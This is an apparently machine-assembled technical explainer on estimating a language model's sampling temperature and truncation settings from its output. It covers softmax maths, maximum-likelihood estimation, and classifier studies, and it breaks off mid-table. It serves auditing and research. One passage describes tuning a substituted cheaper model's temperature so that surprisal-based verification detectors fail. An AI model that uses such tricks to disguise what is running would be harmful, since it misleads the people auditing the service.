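# Inferring sampling temperature and decoding settings from a language model's own text

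## Decoding settings and what a language model can see of them

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate procedure with adjustable settings picks one. The best-known setting is temperature, a number that controls how random the picks are. Text written at a very low temperature tends towards the obvious word, and text written at a very high one can break down into nonsense, so a reader can try to infer the settings from the finished text alone. A user can also ask the model that wrote the text, but researchers disagree about what a correct answer would show.

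### How a model produces a token

A language model's input is its context, which is the prompt plus everything the model has produced so far. The context passes through a stack of layers, which produce one raw score, a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens the model can produce. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction to language models for researchers, gives the size of a typical vocabulary as 50,000 to 200,000 entries. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, called the model distribution, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that all the values are positive and sum to 1.

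Software then draws one token at random from the possible tokens, according to their probabilities, and appends it to the context. The model runs again on the longer context. The loop stops when the draw produces a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit.

Temperature enters between the logits and the softmax. If $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

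$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the plain softmax. If the model distribution makes one token $r$ times as likely as another, dividing by $T$ makes it $r^{1/T}$ times as likely. The ranking of the tokens stays the same at every temperature. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a prompt that describes a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, and leaves the last word open. At temperature 1, the model gave "light" 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%, a ratio of about 76 to 1. At temperature 3, it gave them 34.4% and 8.1%, a ratio of about 4 to 1, which is roughly the cube root of 76. Much of the probability that "light" lost went to words that had almost none before, such as "moisture", which rose from 0.05% to 2.7%.

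As $T$ falls towards zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. The formula is undefined at zero, so software treats that setting as greedy decoding, which involves no randomness and always picks the token with the highest logit. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on servers, switches to greedy decoding at any temperature below 0.00001. Barolo describes the output of greedy decoding as boring and repetitive.

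### Cutting off the tail

At any temperature above zero, the formula gives every token some chance of being sampled. These small chances add up because the vocabulary is so large. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) sampled from the unaltered distribution of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and got incoherent text. They attributed this to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. Truncation removes the tail by using a rule to choose the permitted tokens, setting the probability of all others to zero and rescaling the permitted tokens' probabilities to sum to 1.

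Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens. Holtzman and colleagues argued that no single *k* suits every context, because hundreds of words are reasonable in some places and only one or two in others. Their alternative, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least *p*. The size of that set changes from step to step, usually between one token and about a thousand.

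Min-p, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, instead sets the cut-off relative to the top token's probability. The user chooses a fraction, say 0.1, and the rule drops every token with less than that fraction of the top token's probability. If the top token has a probability of 0.6, the cut-off is 0.06. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) treats all these rules as one operation with different conditions for keeping a token, and also lists ε-sampling, which uses a fixed probability as the cut-off.

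### A worked example

Take an invented model with four tokens in its vocabulary and the context "She left her keys on the". Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "desk", 1.2 for "shelf", 0.5 for "sofa" and 0 for "piano". At temperature 0.5 the division doubles them, to 4.0, 2.4, 1.0 and 0. At 1.5 it shrinks them to 1.33, 0.8, 0.33 and 0. Softmax then gives these probabilities, rounded to three places:

| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
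|---|---|---|---|---|
| desk | 2.0 | 0.787 | 0.553 | 0.451 |
| shelf | 1.2 | 0.159 | 0.249 | 0.264 |
| sofa | 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| piano | 0 | 0.014 | 0.075 | 0.119 |

Now apply top-p with *p* = 0.9 to each column. At temperature 0.5, "desk" and "shelf" together reach 0.946, so the other two tokens go. At temperature 1 it takes three tokens to pass 0.9. At 1.5 the first three reach only 0.881, and all four stay. After rescaling, the output distributions are:

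| Next token | T = 0.5, top-p 0.9 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | T = 1.5, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| desk | 0.832 | 0.598 | 0.451 |
| shelf | 0.168 | 0.269 | 0.264 |
| sofa | 0 | 0.133 | 0.166 |
| piano | 0 | 0 | 0.119 |

So the same top-p setting forbids two tokens, one or none, depending on the temperature. Top-p and temperature also leave different evidence. A single "piano" rules out the settings in the first two columns of this second table, because top-p forbids that token there, whereas temperature alone forbids nothing and only changes how often each token appears.

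These figures assume that temperature is applied before truncation, as in vLLM, which applies temperature, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. This order is not universal. Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* on samplers warns that users can combine these steps and that their order changes the final distribution. An example command in *Sampling args in llama-server*, a guide to a program for running models on one's own hardware, puts top-k, top-p and min-p before temperature. With that order, top-p 0.9 would work on the probabilities at temperature 1 and remove "piano" every time. Temperature 1.5 would then spread the remaining probability as 0.512, 0.300 and 0.188. The same settings, temperature 1.5 and top-p 0.9, can therefore put the keys on the piano about 12% of the time or never, depending on the order, so anyone trying to recover the settings from text has to assume an order too.

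### Where the settings act

*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) depicts a text-generation service as two components in sequence. The language model produces what the paper calls the inner probability distribution (the model distribution), and the decoding algorithm turns it into the final one (the output distribution). The decoding algorithm passes only the chosen token back to the model.

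vLLM's code has the same separation. Its sampler takes the finished logits and a separate record of settings, which includes a temperature for each request. One server can therefore run two users' requests through the same weights at the same time, one at temperature 0.2 and the other at 1.3. The sampler divides the logits by $T$ after the layers have run for that token, so the model computes the same logits for a given context at either temperature.

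The weights cannot hold the current value either, because training ended before the request arrived. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, make this point about Google's Gemini models. The caller sets the temperature through the programming interface (for Gemini 1.0 Pro, from 0 to 2, with a default of 1.0), so the model could not report it from training data alone. Comșa and Shanahan add that training data can contain explanations of temperature and samples of text from high and low settings. This general knowledge helps only if the context contains something to apply it to.

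A model's decoding settings can usually influence what it later writes about them, because each sampled token joins the context. If the sampler draws "piano", that word is part of the input at every later step, and a later sentence about the temperature can depend on it. Comșa and Shanahan base their case for calling such a report introspection on this causal route.

The effect can also compound, because the settings change the contexts the model responds to, though not how it responds to a given context. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large and found that text sampled from the full model distribution was less likely than human writing under the model's own probabilities. They attribute this to improbable tokens building up a context from which the model has trouble returning to ordinary text. In the other direction, they found that each repetition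 of a phrase made a further repetition more probable.

At the start of a new conversation, a model has none of its own text from which to infer its decoding settings. If the first message asks "What is your temperature?", the model computes the same probabilities for its first token, before those settings are applied, whatever they are. It gains evidence only as it writes, and a short answer provides very little.

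### Right answers by other routes

A language model can state its temperature correctly without inferring it from its own text. The system prompt, a block of instructions that an operator places before the conversation, may include the value. An agent with access to tools might look it up in a configuration file. In both cases, the model only has to repeat a number that is already in its context.

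A model can also be right by guessing the usual default. If most requests run at 1.0, a model that always answers "1.0" is right most of the time. Some commercial services no longer let the caller set the temperature; Barolo notes that GPT-5 does not accept a temperature parameter. A right answer is evidence that the model inferred the temperature only if the experiment varies the temperature and keeps the value out of the prompt.

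Temperature can also affect the model's answer directly, because the sampler draws the answer as well as the text. Suppose a model asked to reply HIGH or LOW gives LOW a probability of 80% at temperature 1, whatever text it has just written. It would answer HIGH about 6% of the time at temperature 0.5, 20% at 1, and about 28% at 1.5. HIGH answers would become more frequent as the true temperature rose, even though the text had no influence on them. An experimenter can remove this effect by asking for the verdict in a separate call at a fixed temperature. The effect remains when the model writes and judges in a single response at one setting.

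### What an inferrer may hold

Decoding settings are hardest to infer when a reader has only the text, because the reader must judge which words were improbable without knowing what the user asked for. A run of strange images may come from a high temperature or from a request for surrealist verse.

Reading the text together with its prompt resolves many such cases, but it doesn't reveal the probability of each word. The reader, whether a person or another model, can only roughly estimate which words were likely, and those estimates may not match the probabilities of the model that wrote the text.

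A reader who has the model distribution for each token can compare it with the tokens that the sampler picked. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, calculates a temperature from this information. Anyone with a copy of the weights can obtain the distribution by running the prompt and the text back through the model, and some services return probabilities along with the text. However, the decoding step may have already changed the returned probabilities. By default, vLLM now reports values from before temperature and penalties are applied, whereas its previous version reported them from after. An estimator that mistook temperature-adjusted probabilities for the model distribution would estimate a temperature near 1 whatever the true setting.

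Finally, the inferrer may be allowed to query the system again. A single text gives only one draw from each context, but sending the same prompt many times gives many draws from the same context, and their frequencies approximate the output distribution. The model distribution is still useful, because different settings can produce the same frequencies. In the example above, "desk" at 0.832 and "shelf" at 0.168 came from a fairly flat model distribution at temperature 0.5 with truncation, but a more peaked one at temperature 1 could produce the same frequencies. Naseh and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who can query the system and also see some of the inner probabilities; those of the top two tokens are enough for every stage of their method.

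The model that wrote the text has that text, and normally the prompt, in its context. It also computed the model distribution for every token as it wrote, but those distributions may not be able to influence what it later writes about its temperature. A second copy of the same weights, given the same prompt and text, would carry out the same computation.

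## How much a text reveals about its temperature

A reader who can run the model that wrote a text can compute the logits behind every token, which leaves the temperature as the single unknown number. The usual way to estimate it is maximum likelihood, which picks the temperature that makes the observed text most probable. Mikhaylovskiy gives a short derivation of this estimate for language models. It is harder to determine how far off the estimate can be on a short text, and what the estimate means when the reader has a different model.

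### The maximum-likelihood estimate

For any trial temperature, the softmax formula gives the probability of each token in the text, given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. That product is a very small number, so the derivation uses its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and peaks at the same temperature. Let $u_l^{(i)}$ be the logit of vocabulary entry $l$ at step $i$, and $u_{obs}^{(i)}$ the logit of the token that actually appears there. The log-likelihood of a text of $N$ tokens is

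$$\mathcal{L}(T) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{u_{obs}^{(i)}}{T} - \log\sum_{l}\exp\left(\frac{u_l^{(i)}}{T}\right)\right]$$

The first term comes from the token in the text, the second from the division that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To find the peak, take the derivative with respect to $T$. The first term contributes $-u_{obs}^{(i)}/T^2$. The second contributes an average of all the logits at that step, each weighted by its token's probability at temperature $T$, again divided by $T^2$. This average is the expected logit: if the sampler drew from the same context many times, the logits of its picks would average out to this value. With $\mathbb{E}[u^{(i)}\mid T]$ as its symbol, the derivative is

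$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dT} = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbb{E}[u^{(i)}\mid T] - u_{obs}^{(i)}\right)$$

At the peak the derivative is zero, so the estimated temperature $\hat{T}$ satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_{obs}^{(i)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}[u^{(i)}\mid \hat{T}]$$

To estimate the temperature, a program adds up the logits of the tokens in the text, adds up the expected logits at a trial temperature, and adjusts the trial temperature until the two totals agree. If the text's total is higher, its tokens were more predictable than that temperature would make them, so the program lowers the trial temperature.

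The totals can agree at only one temperature, because the expected logit falls steadily as $T$ rises, from the top logit near zero to the plain average over the vocabulary at very high temperatures. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the likelihood has a single peak as long as at least one observed choice was not the model's top choice. If every token was the top choice, the likelihood keeps rising as the temperature falls, and the estimate is zero. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026), a paper on training language models by reinforcement learning, also proves that the likelihood of a single response has one peak in $T$.

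The method works as well with probabilities as with raw logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that dividing the log-probabilities by $T$ and applying softmax gives the same result as dividing the logits. The log-probabilities must be computed at temperature 1. vLLM reports these by default, and according to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), OpenAI's interface typically returns them too. The probability of the chosen token alone is not enough, because the expected logit is an average over the whole vocabulary.

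The balance can also be stated without logits. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability, and the expected surprisal at a given step is the entropy of the distribution there. In *API-TAIL*, a method for checking which model a commercial service is really running, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) express the likelihood condition in these terms. At the estimated temperature, the text's total surprisal equals the total entropy summed over its steps.

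All of this mathematics originated outside language modeling. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same balance of observed and expected logits to correct overconfident classifiers. In *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions*, Reverdy and Leonard (2015) treat an unknown temperature as one example of a parameter that maximum likelihood can recover from choices among options of known value. Mikhaylovskiy extends the estimate to any text, including text that no model wrote.

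### How precise the estimate is

Precision depends on how sharply the likelihood peaks. If it peaks sharply, temperatures near $\hat{T}$ fit the text much worse than $\hat{T}$ does; if it is nearly flat, many temperatures fit almost equally well. Statisticians measure the expected sharpness as Fisher information. For one token it is

$$I(T) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_T(u)}{T^4}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_T(u)$ is the variance of the logit that the sampler picks at temperature $T$. Mattei and Loureiro show that the curvature of the log-likelihood in $1/T$ is this variance, and converting from $1/T$ to $T$ adds the factor $1/T^4$. Physicists use the same formula for thermometers. In *Quantum dial* (2026) the information that a small probe carries about its temperature is the variance of its energy divided by $T^4$, up to a physical constant, and a logit corresponds to an energy with its sign reversed.

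Information adds up over tokens, and for a long text the standard error, the typical size of the miss, is about one over the square root of the total:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat{T}) \approx \frac{T^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}_T(u^{(i)})}}$$

A token gives almost no information about the temperature when the model is nearly certain, because the sampler would pick the same token at any ordinary temperature. It also gives none when all the logits are equal, because the choice is then uniform at any temperature. Reverdy and Leonard cite equal logits as a case where the data cannot distinguish between parameter values.

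Suppose that every step offers two tokens and that the top one's logit is higher by 2. At temperature 1, the top token has a probability of 0.881, so it should appear about 17.6 times in 20 draws on average. With only two tokens, the balance condition is met at the temperature where the top token's probability equals its observed share. If the top token appears 18 times, that share is 0.9, and the estimated temperature is about 0.91.

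| Top choices in 20 draws | Estimated temperature | Chance of this count when T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 8% |
| 19 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 18 | 0.91 | 27% |
| 17 | 1.15 | 22% |
| 16 | 1.44 | 13% |
| 15 | 1.82 | 6% |

One draw more or less moves the estimate by about 0.25, and all these counts are unremarkable when the true temperature is 1. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a standard error of about 0.35 for 20 tokens and 0.11 for 200, because the variance of the picked logit is $2^2 \times 0.881 \times 0.119$, or about 0.42. A run of 20 top choices out of 20 is still evidence against high temperatures, since it would happen only about 5% of the time at temperature 1.1 and less often above that. It does not rule out low temperatures.

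If the gap is 8, the top token has a probability of 0.9997 at temperature 1, the variance drops to about 0.021, and the standard error for 20 tokens is about 1.5. This understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes a long text. In more than 99% of such 20-token texts, every token is the top choice and the estimated temperature is zero.

A gap of 2 is close to the best case for two tokens. The two-level formula in *Quantum dial* implies that the error, as a fraction of the temperature, is smallest when the gap is about 2.4 times the temperature and the top token has a probability of about 92%. With 200 tokens sampled under those conditions, the error is still about 11%. A larger vocabulary can reduce the error because more possible tokens allow more variance, but the improvement may be small. At temperature 1, the four words in the earlier example about the keys give a variance of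 0.45, hardly more than two tokens do.

The models that most people use are closer to the gap of 8 than base models are. Alignment tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, concentrates probability on fewer tokens. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this in base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama models using a branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at a typical step. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) summarises the effect as a fall from about 12 in base models to about 1.2 in aligned ones. In the first paper, the branching factor also shrinks as an output grows longer, so later tokens may reveal less about temperature than earlier ones. At 1.2, most steps offer little choice of token and an estimate depends on the few that do, so one sentence from a confident model is weak evidence of its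 temperature.

Detecting a small difference in temperature takes a lot of text. At 0.42 units of information per token, it takes about 3,800 tokens to reach a standard error of 0.025, which is small enough to separate 1.0 from 1.1 comfortably. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tested this same comparison as part of checking whether a provider ran a model as advertised. The checker had the model, the claimed settings and the random seed, so it could predict nearly every token exactly. With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, it still needed up to a few thousand tokens to detect a temperature of 1.1 when the provider claimed 1.0. With the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, numerical differences between types of processor hid the change from the main test, but average surprisal, which can be computed without the seed, detected it.

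### A temperature relative to a model

The derivation assumes that the logits are known. Without them, a reader cannot separate the temperature from the scale of the logits, however long the text is, because the softmax formula depends only on the logits divided by the temperature. The model in the example about the keys had logits of 2.0, 1.2, 0.5 and 0. A second model with logits of 4.0, 2.4, 1.0 and 0, sampled at temperature 2, would produce the same probabilities as the first at temperature 1. In general, sampling at temperature $T$ is equivalent to dividing all the logits by $T$ and sampling at temperature 1.

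The same problem arises whenever someone infers preferences from noisy choices. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which studies how to recover players' rewards from how they play, calls it a "multiplicative scale ambiguity" because doubling both the rewards and the randomness parameter leaves the players' behavior unchanged. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same point about a single decision-maker, whose choices alone do not identify an unknown softmax temperature.

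A text has a temperature only relative to a reference model. If the reference is the model that wrote the text, the estimated temperature reflects the sampler's setting. With any other reference, it also reflects the differences between the two models. Suppose fine-tuning only doubled a base model's logits. Text that the tuned model wrote at temperature 1 would then have an estimated temperature of 0.5 relative to the base model, and text that the base model wrote at temperature 1 would have an estimated temperature of 2 relative to the tuned model. Real fine-tuning also changes which tokens rank highest, and no single temperature can account for that.

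Someone who wants to hide a change of model can exploit this ambiguity. Karvonen and colleagues took versions of Llama 3.1 8B that are cheaper to run, one with its weights rounded to 4 bits and another with a compressed cache, and adjusted the temperature until their text had the same average surprisal under the original model as the original's own text. Detectors that relied on average surprisal then did little better than chance.

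Factors other than the temperature setting can also shift the fit. A repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens already used, makes the text more or less surprising than the reader's logits imply, and so does a system prompt that the reader doesn't know about. A method that fits only temperature accounts for this difference with a higher or lower value, so Mei and colleagues call theirs an "effective temperature".

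### What one text shows about truncation

A single token can rule out a truncation setting that would have excluded it, as "piano" did in the example about the keys. To test a value of top-p, the reader adds up, for each token in the text, the probabilities of all the tokens ranked above it. If that sum reaches $p$, the token lay outside the nucleus, and a sampler using that $p$ could not have picked it. At temperature 1, the words ranked above "piano" have a total probability of about 0.925, so its appearance rules out $p = 0.9$ but not $p = 0.95$. For top-k, $k$ must be at least the rank of the lowest-ranked token in the text.

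The absence of such tokens is much weaker evidence. Suppose a reader suspects top-p 0.9, and 10% of the probability lies outside the nucleus at every step. An untruncated sampler would miss that tail for 10 tokens in a row 35% of the time, and for 30 tokens about 4% of the time. Thirty tokens would then be fairly persuasive, but top-p 0.9 usually removes less than 10%, because the nucleus usually holds more than 90% of the probability. "Piano" has a probability of 7.5%, and 30 draws at temperature 1 would miss it about one time in ten. Where the model gives its top word 99%, the excluded tail is 1%, and 30 untruncated draws would miss it 74% of the time.

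Maximum likelihood estimates $p$ poorly from a short text. A value of $p$ has zero likelihood if any token in the text falls outside the nucleus it defines. Among the remaining values, a smaller nucleus gives each observed token a higher probability after rescaling, so the likelihood never falls as $p$ decreases. The estimate is therefore the smallest $p$ that keeps every observed token in the nucleus, and it will be too low whenever the text contains no token from near the edge of the true nucleus.

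An estimator that ignores truncation also gets the temperature wrong. In the keys example at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9, the sampler never picks "piano", so over many draws the average observed logit rises from 1.47 to 1.58, and the balance condition gives a temperature of about 0.78. With enough draws to measure the ratio between "desk" and "shelf" well, a reader could notice the mistake, because a real temperature of 0.78 would widen that ratio, whereas truncation doesn't change it.

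A token outside the nucleus refutes the claimed settings only as reliably as the reader can calculate the token probabilities. Rounding, hardware differences, or a wrong assumption about whether the software applies temperature before truncation can move a token across the edge of the nucleus. In the method of Karvonen and colleagues, a token outside the permitted set is in principle infinite evidence against the claimed settings, but they cap the score so that a few rare outliers don't decide the result.

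Changes in truncation become detectable with more text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) includes a case study on detecting responses generated with combinations of temperature and top-p other than the default of temperature 0.5 and top-p 1. The study used Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems and real user conversations. The paper's test compares the ranks of the observed responses with those of responses from a local copy of the model, and it detected the changes more reliably than two standard statistical tests. The test checks whether text fits a given setting but does not estimate which setting produced it.

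### Recovering the temperature with the same model

Mikhaylovskiy tested the maximum-likelihood estimate on small and medium-sized open models from six families: Qwen, Llama, gemma, Phi, granite and DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models. Each model wrote 10 texts of 200 tokens at each of 25 temperatures, from 0.001 to 2.401 in steps of 0.1. Each text started from a single random token instead of a prompt. The tests used no truncation or repetition penalty, so the bias in the "piano" example doesn't affect the results. All the models ran with 4-bit weights.

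When the temperature of a model's text was estimated using that model's own logits, the estimates for most models did not differ significantly from the true setting in the middle of the range. At both ends of the range, the estimates for all models had clear, systematic errors.

The behaviour at low temperatures is what the precision formula predicts. At temperature 0.1, a logit gap of 2 acts like a gap of 20, and the second token comes up once in almost 500 million draws. Lower settings produce the same text, so a reader cannot tell from it which one the sampler used. Mikhaylovskiy calls the problem ill-posed and says it needs some form of regularisation, an extra assumption that pulls the answer towards plausible values. One candidate from the older literature is a version of Reverdy and Leonard's estimator that adds a prior, a statement of which values are likely before seeing the data.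 A prior would stop the estimate from collapsing to zero, but for a text made up entirely of top choices, the estimate would depend mostly on the prior.

The error at high temperatures was systematic and has no explanation yet. The formula predicts more scatter there (in the two-token example, the standard error for 200 tokens is 0.11 at temperature 1 and 0.32 at temperature 2), but scatter mostly averages out over ten texts. One possible cause, which the paper does not discuss, is the conversion of text back to tokens. At a high temperature, the sampler may build a word from unusual fragments where the usual tokenisation has one common token. Someone who retokenises the text would then score the common token, which the sampler never drew, and would estimate too low a temperature. Repeating the estimate with the original tokens would test this.

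Mei and colleagues recovered the temperature closely under more realistic conditions. They sent ordinary user prompts to commercial services running Qwen3.8-27B at temperature 0.5, with answers of at most 30 tokens, and scored the returned text with their own copy of the weights. Fitting one temperature to a batch of 200 answers by maximum likelihood gave 0.498 on average. When a previous release of the same model wrote 10% of the answers, the fit rose to 0.561, because those answers contain tokens to which Qwen3.8-27B assigns low probability. A provider using a slightly different setting could equally well cause such a rise, so their method uses the fitted temperature only as a correction and then looks for individual answers that remain improbable after it.

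Estimating temperature from a batch of texts averages over differences in content that can dominate the estimate from a single text. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* fits a separate temperature to each of a model's attempts at a task. Attempts that earned above-average reward clustered at different best-fitting temperatures from those that earned less. The temperature fitted to one text therefore depends partly on what the model happened to write, not only on the temperature setting.

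### Reading another model's text

Mikhaylovskiy also estimated the temperature of each model's text using the other models' logits. For some pairs, this worked about as well as using the logits of the model that wrote the text. These were mostly pairs of similar models in the Qwen, granite and Llama families. For example, estimates using Qwen3-8B's logits tracked the temperature of Qwen3-4B's text well.

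Other models consistently overestimated the temperature. DeepSeek's distilled models often did, even on text from another of these models, while base models never did. Mikhaylovskiy attributes this to the narrower distributions of fine-tuned models, especially those trained to reason. This fits the argument about scale, because a model with a narrower distribution than the one that generated the text assigns ordinary text a lower probability, which only a higher temperature estimate can explain.

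A constant overestimate would be easy to correct, given some texts of known temperature, but some errors were not constant. When one DeepSeek distill estimated the temperature of text from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its estimates followed an S-shaped curve, so the error changed with the true temperature. In other pairs, often including a gemma or Phi model, the estimates had little or no correlation with the true temperature, as when gemma-3-1b-it was given text from Qwen3-14B. Rescaling the logits cannot explain a lack of correlation. The two models must assign high probability to different tokens, and the estimate then reflects that difference more than the sampling temperature.

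Across all pairs, models estimated temperature with a lower average absolute error when the text came from a model in their own family. DeepSeek, Gemma and Phi models made poor estimates, and their own temperatures were also estimated poorly. Base models had a slight advantage overall, but both base and fine-tuned models did best on text from their own type, most clearly in the Llama family. Larger models were slightly better at estimating temperature, and Qwen3-14B Base was the best.

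These results come from English text generated from a single random token. A chat model normally works inside a conversation format, and without one its output distribution may be less typical of its behaviour. This may partly explain the poor results for some tuned families.

### The temperature of human writing

The equation also gives a temperature for human-written texts, even though human writers have no temperature setting. Mikhaylovskiy used Qwen3-14B Base to estimate this temperature for 300 texts from each of nine collections. The spread is the standard deviation across texts.

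| Collection | Mean temperature | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (news items) | 1.10 | 0.07 |
| Jokes | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 1.09 | 0.10 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 1.03 | 0.05 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| Poetry | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant) | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Python code | 0.92 | 0.15 |

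Training should produce values near 1. A base model learns to match the probabilities of human text, and if it matched them perfectly, human text would have the same average surprisal under the model as text sampled from it at temperature 1. Using a base model matters here because, as Mattei and Loureiro note, pretraining leaves language models fairly well calibrated and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning damages this calibration.

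With 300 texts per collection, the difference between jokes and code is far too large to be sampling noise. It is much less informative about a single text. If the Python estimates follow a bell curve, about three files in ten have an estimated temperature above 1.

Mikhaylovskiy interprets the difference as a measure of how much freedom each kind of writing needs, with creative jokes requiring a flatter distribution and the strict syntax of code a sharper one. The rest of the table fits this interpretation badly, since poetry comes out at 1.01, below school mathematics and news. The definition of the estimate is another reason to doubt it, because code can be very predictable and still have a temperature of 1 if the model's probabilities match that predictability. A value of 0.92 means that this code was more predictable than Qwen3-14B Base's probabilities implied, which could happen because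 the training data included similar code, or because the model's probabilities for code are generally too flat. Running the same files through base models from other families would help show how much of the 0.92 is due to the code and how much to Qwen.

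## Classifiers trained to recognise decoding settings

A trained classifier can infer decoding settings from the text alone, whereas maximum likelihood needs the logits behind every token, which someone who has only the finished text usually cannot compute. The classifier learns from texts whose settings are known, then predicts the most likely setting for a new text. Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proposed this as a research task in *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, to find out whether small changes in how a model generates text leave traces in its output.

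### Ten tasks with one generator

They generated the texts with Grover, a language model that writes news articles. For each of about 90,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, they gave Grover the title and the first few tokens and had it write a new article under every configuration they compared. The classifiers took up to 500 tokens of each generated article as input. They trained the classifiers on 80% of the texts and measured the final accuracy on a separate 10%.

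Of the ten tasks, six varied truncation, three varied how many opening tokens of the original article Grover received, and one varied model size. Tay and colleagues trained five types of classifier on each task, and the table gives the accuracy of the best one.

| What varied | Possible answers | Chance | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 33% | 55% |
| Top-p | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 | 33% | 70% |
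| Top-p | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 | 20% | 60% |
| Top-k | 10, 20, 30 | 33% | 56% |
| Top-k | 10, 30, 50 | 33% | 64% |
| Top-k | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 20% | 40% |
| Opening tokens | 10, 50, 100 | 33% | 46% |
| Opening tokens | 10, 20, 30 | 33% | 35% |
| Opening tokens | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 20% | 24% |
| Model size | Base, Large, Mega | 33% | 44% |

Truncation was easier to recognise than model size, even though models of different sizes have entirely different weights. Values further apart were also easier to tell apart, as one would expect. (The paper's own table puts the gain over chance for five values of *k* at 21%, but 40% against 20% is a gain of about 100%.)

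Unexpectedly, the best classifier did better on five top-p values spaced 0.05 apart than on three with the same spacing, even though it had more values to choose from. If it was no better than before on the three shared values, its accuracy on the two added values, 0.80 and 0.75, must have been about 66%. Stronger truncation may leave clearer traces, or the two extra sets of articles may have improved training. The paper does not discuss this result, and the top-k tasks show no such effect.

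A second round added the original human articles as another class. Accuracy rose because the classifiers recognised more than 90% of these articles. Distinguishing human articles from machine-generated ones was much easier than distinguishing between Grover configurations.

### Most of the signal is in word choice

The simplest of the five classifiers ignores word order. It represents each word as a list of numbers, averages the lists over the whole text and applies a linear formula to the average. In effect, each word has a fixed score for each setting, and the classifier picks the setting with the highest average score. The most complex classifier is a four-layer Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, which can use word order and context.

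The simplest classifier reached 69.2% accuracy in distinguishing top-p values of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, and the Transformer reached 70.2%. Over all ten tasks, they averaged 47.9% and 48.7%. Tay and colleagues conclude that the traces lie mostly in which words appear. This makes sense for truncation, since a smaller nucleus excludes more unlikely words, many of which are rare in the language as a whole.

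Word order may still hold some information. The Transformer's lead was larger on five values of top-p, at 59.7% against 55.9%. It was also a small network trained only on the task's own articles, so a large pretrained model might find patterns that it missed. One such pattern is repetition, which becomes more common at settings that favour high-probability words. Fixed scores for individual words cannot capture this repetition.

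None of the ten tasks varied temperature. The experiments used one generator, now old, and one genre. Tay and colleagues trained each classifier on labelled output from that generator and did not test it on text from another model. The classifiers chose from a short list that always contained the right answer, which is easier than estimating an unknown value of *p*.

### Little direct work on current models

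A brief literature search found no later classifier trained to name the temperature or truncation setting behind a chat model's text, though training data for one is easy to produce. For *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026) generated 1.9 billion tokens with 21 models, including GPT-4.1 nano and chat versions of Llama and Qwen. They ran each batch of prompts under one of four presets, from greedy decoding to temperature 1.0 with top-p 0.95 and top-k 30, but did not train detectors to identify the preset. Their best detector for separating human from machine text reached 99.6% accuracy per token. Here too the finer distinction was harder, and detectors that had to pick out one particular model's text from everything else reached 78% to 95%.

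*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) comes closest to a temperature task. The researchers had Llama-3.2-3B, a base model, write a counterpart to each of 2,000 human texts from 11 domains under 37 decoding configurations, with a limit of 512 tokens. They measured the vocabulary of the results but did not try to predict the configuration. One measure, MTLD, is the average number of words in a text before the share of distinct words falls below 72%. Another is perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal.

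| Source of the texts | MTLD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 28 | 2.6 |
| Top-p 0.5 | 29 | 2.7 |
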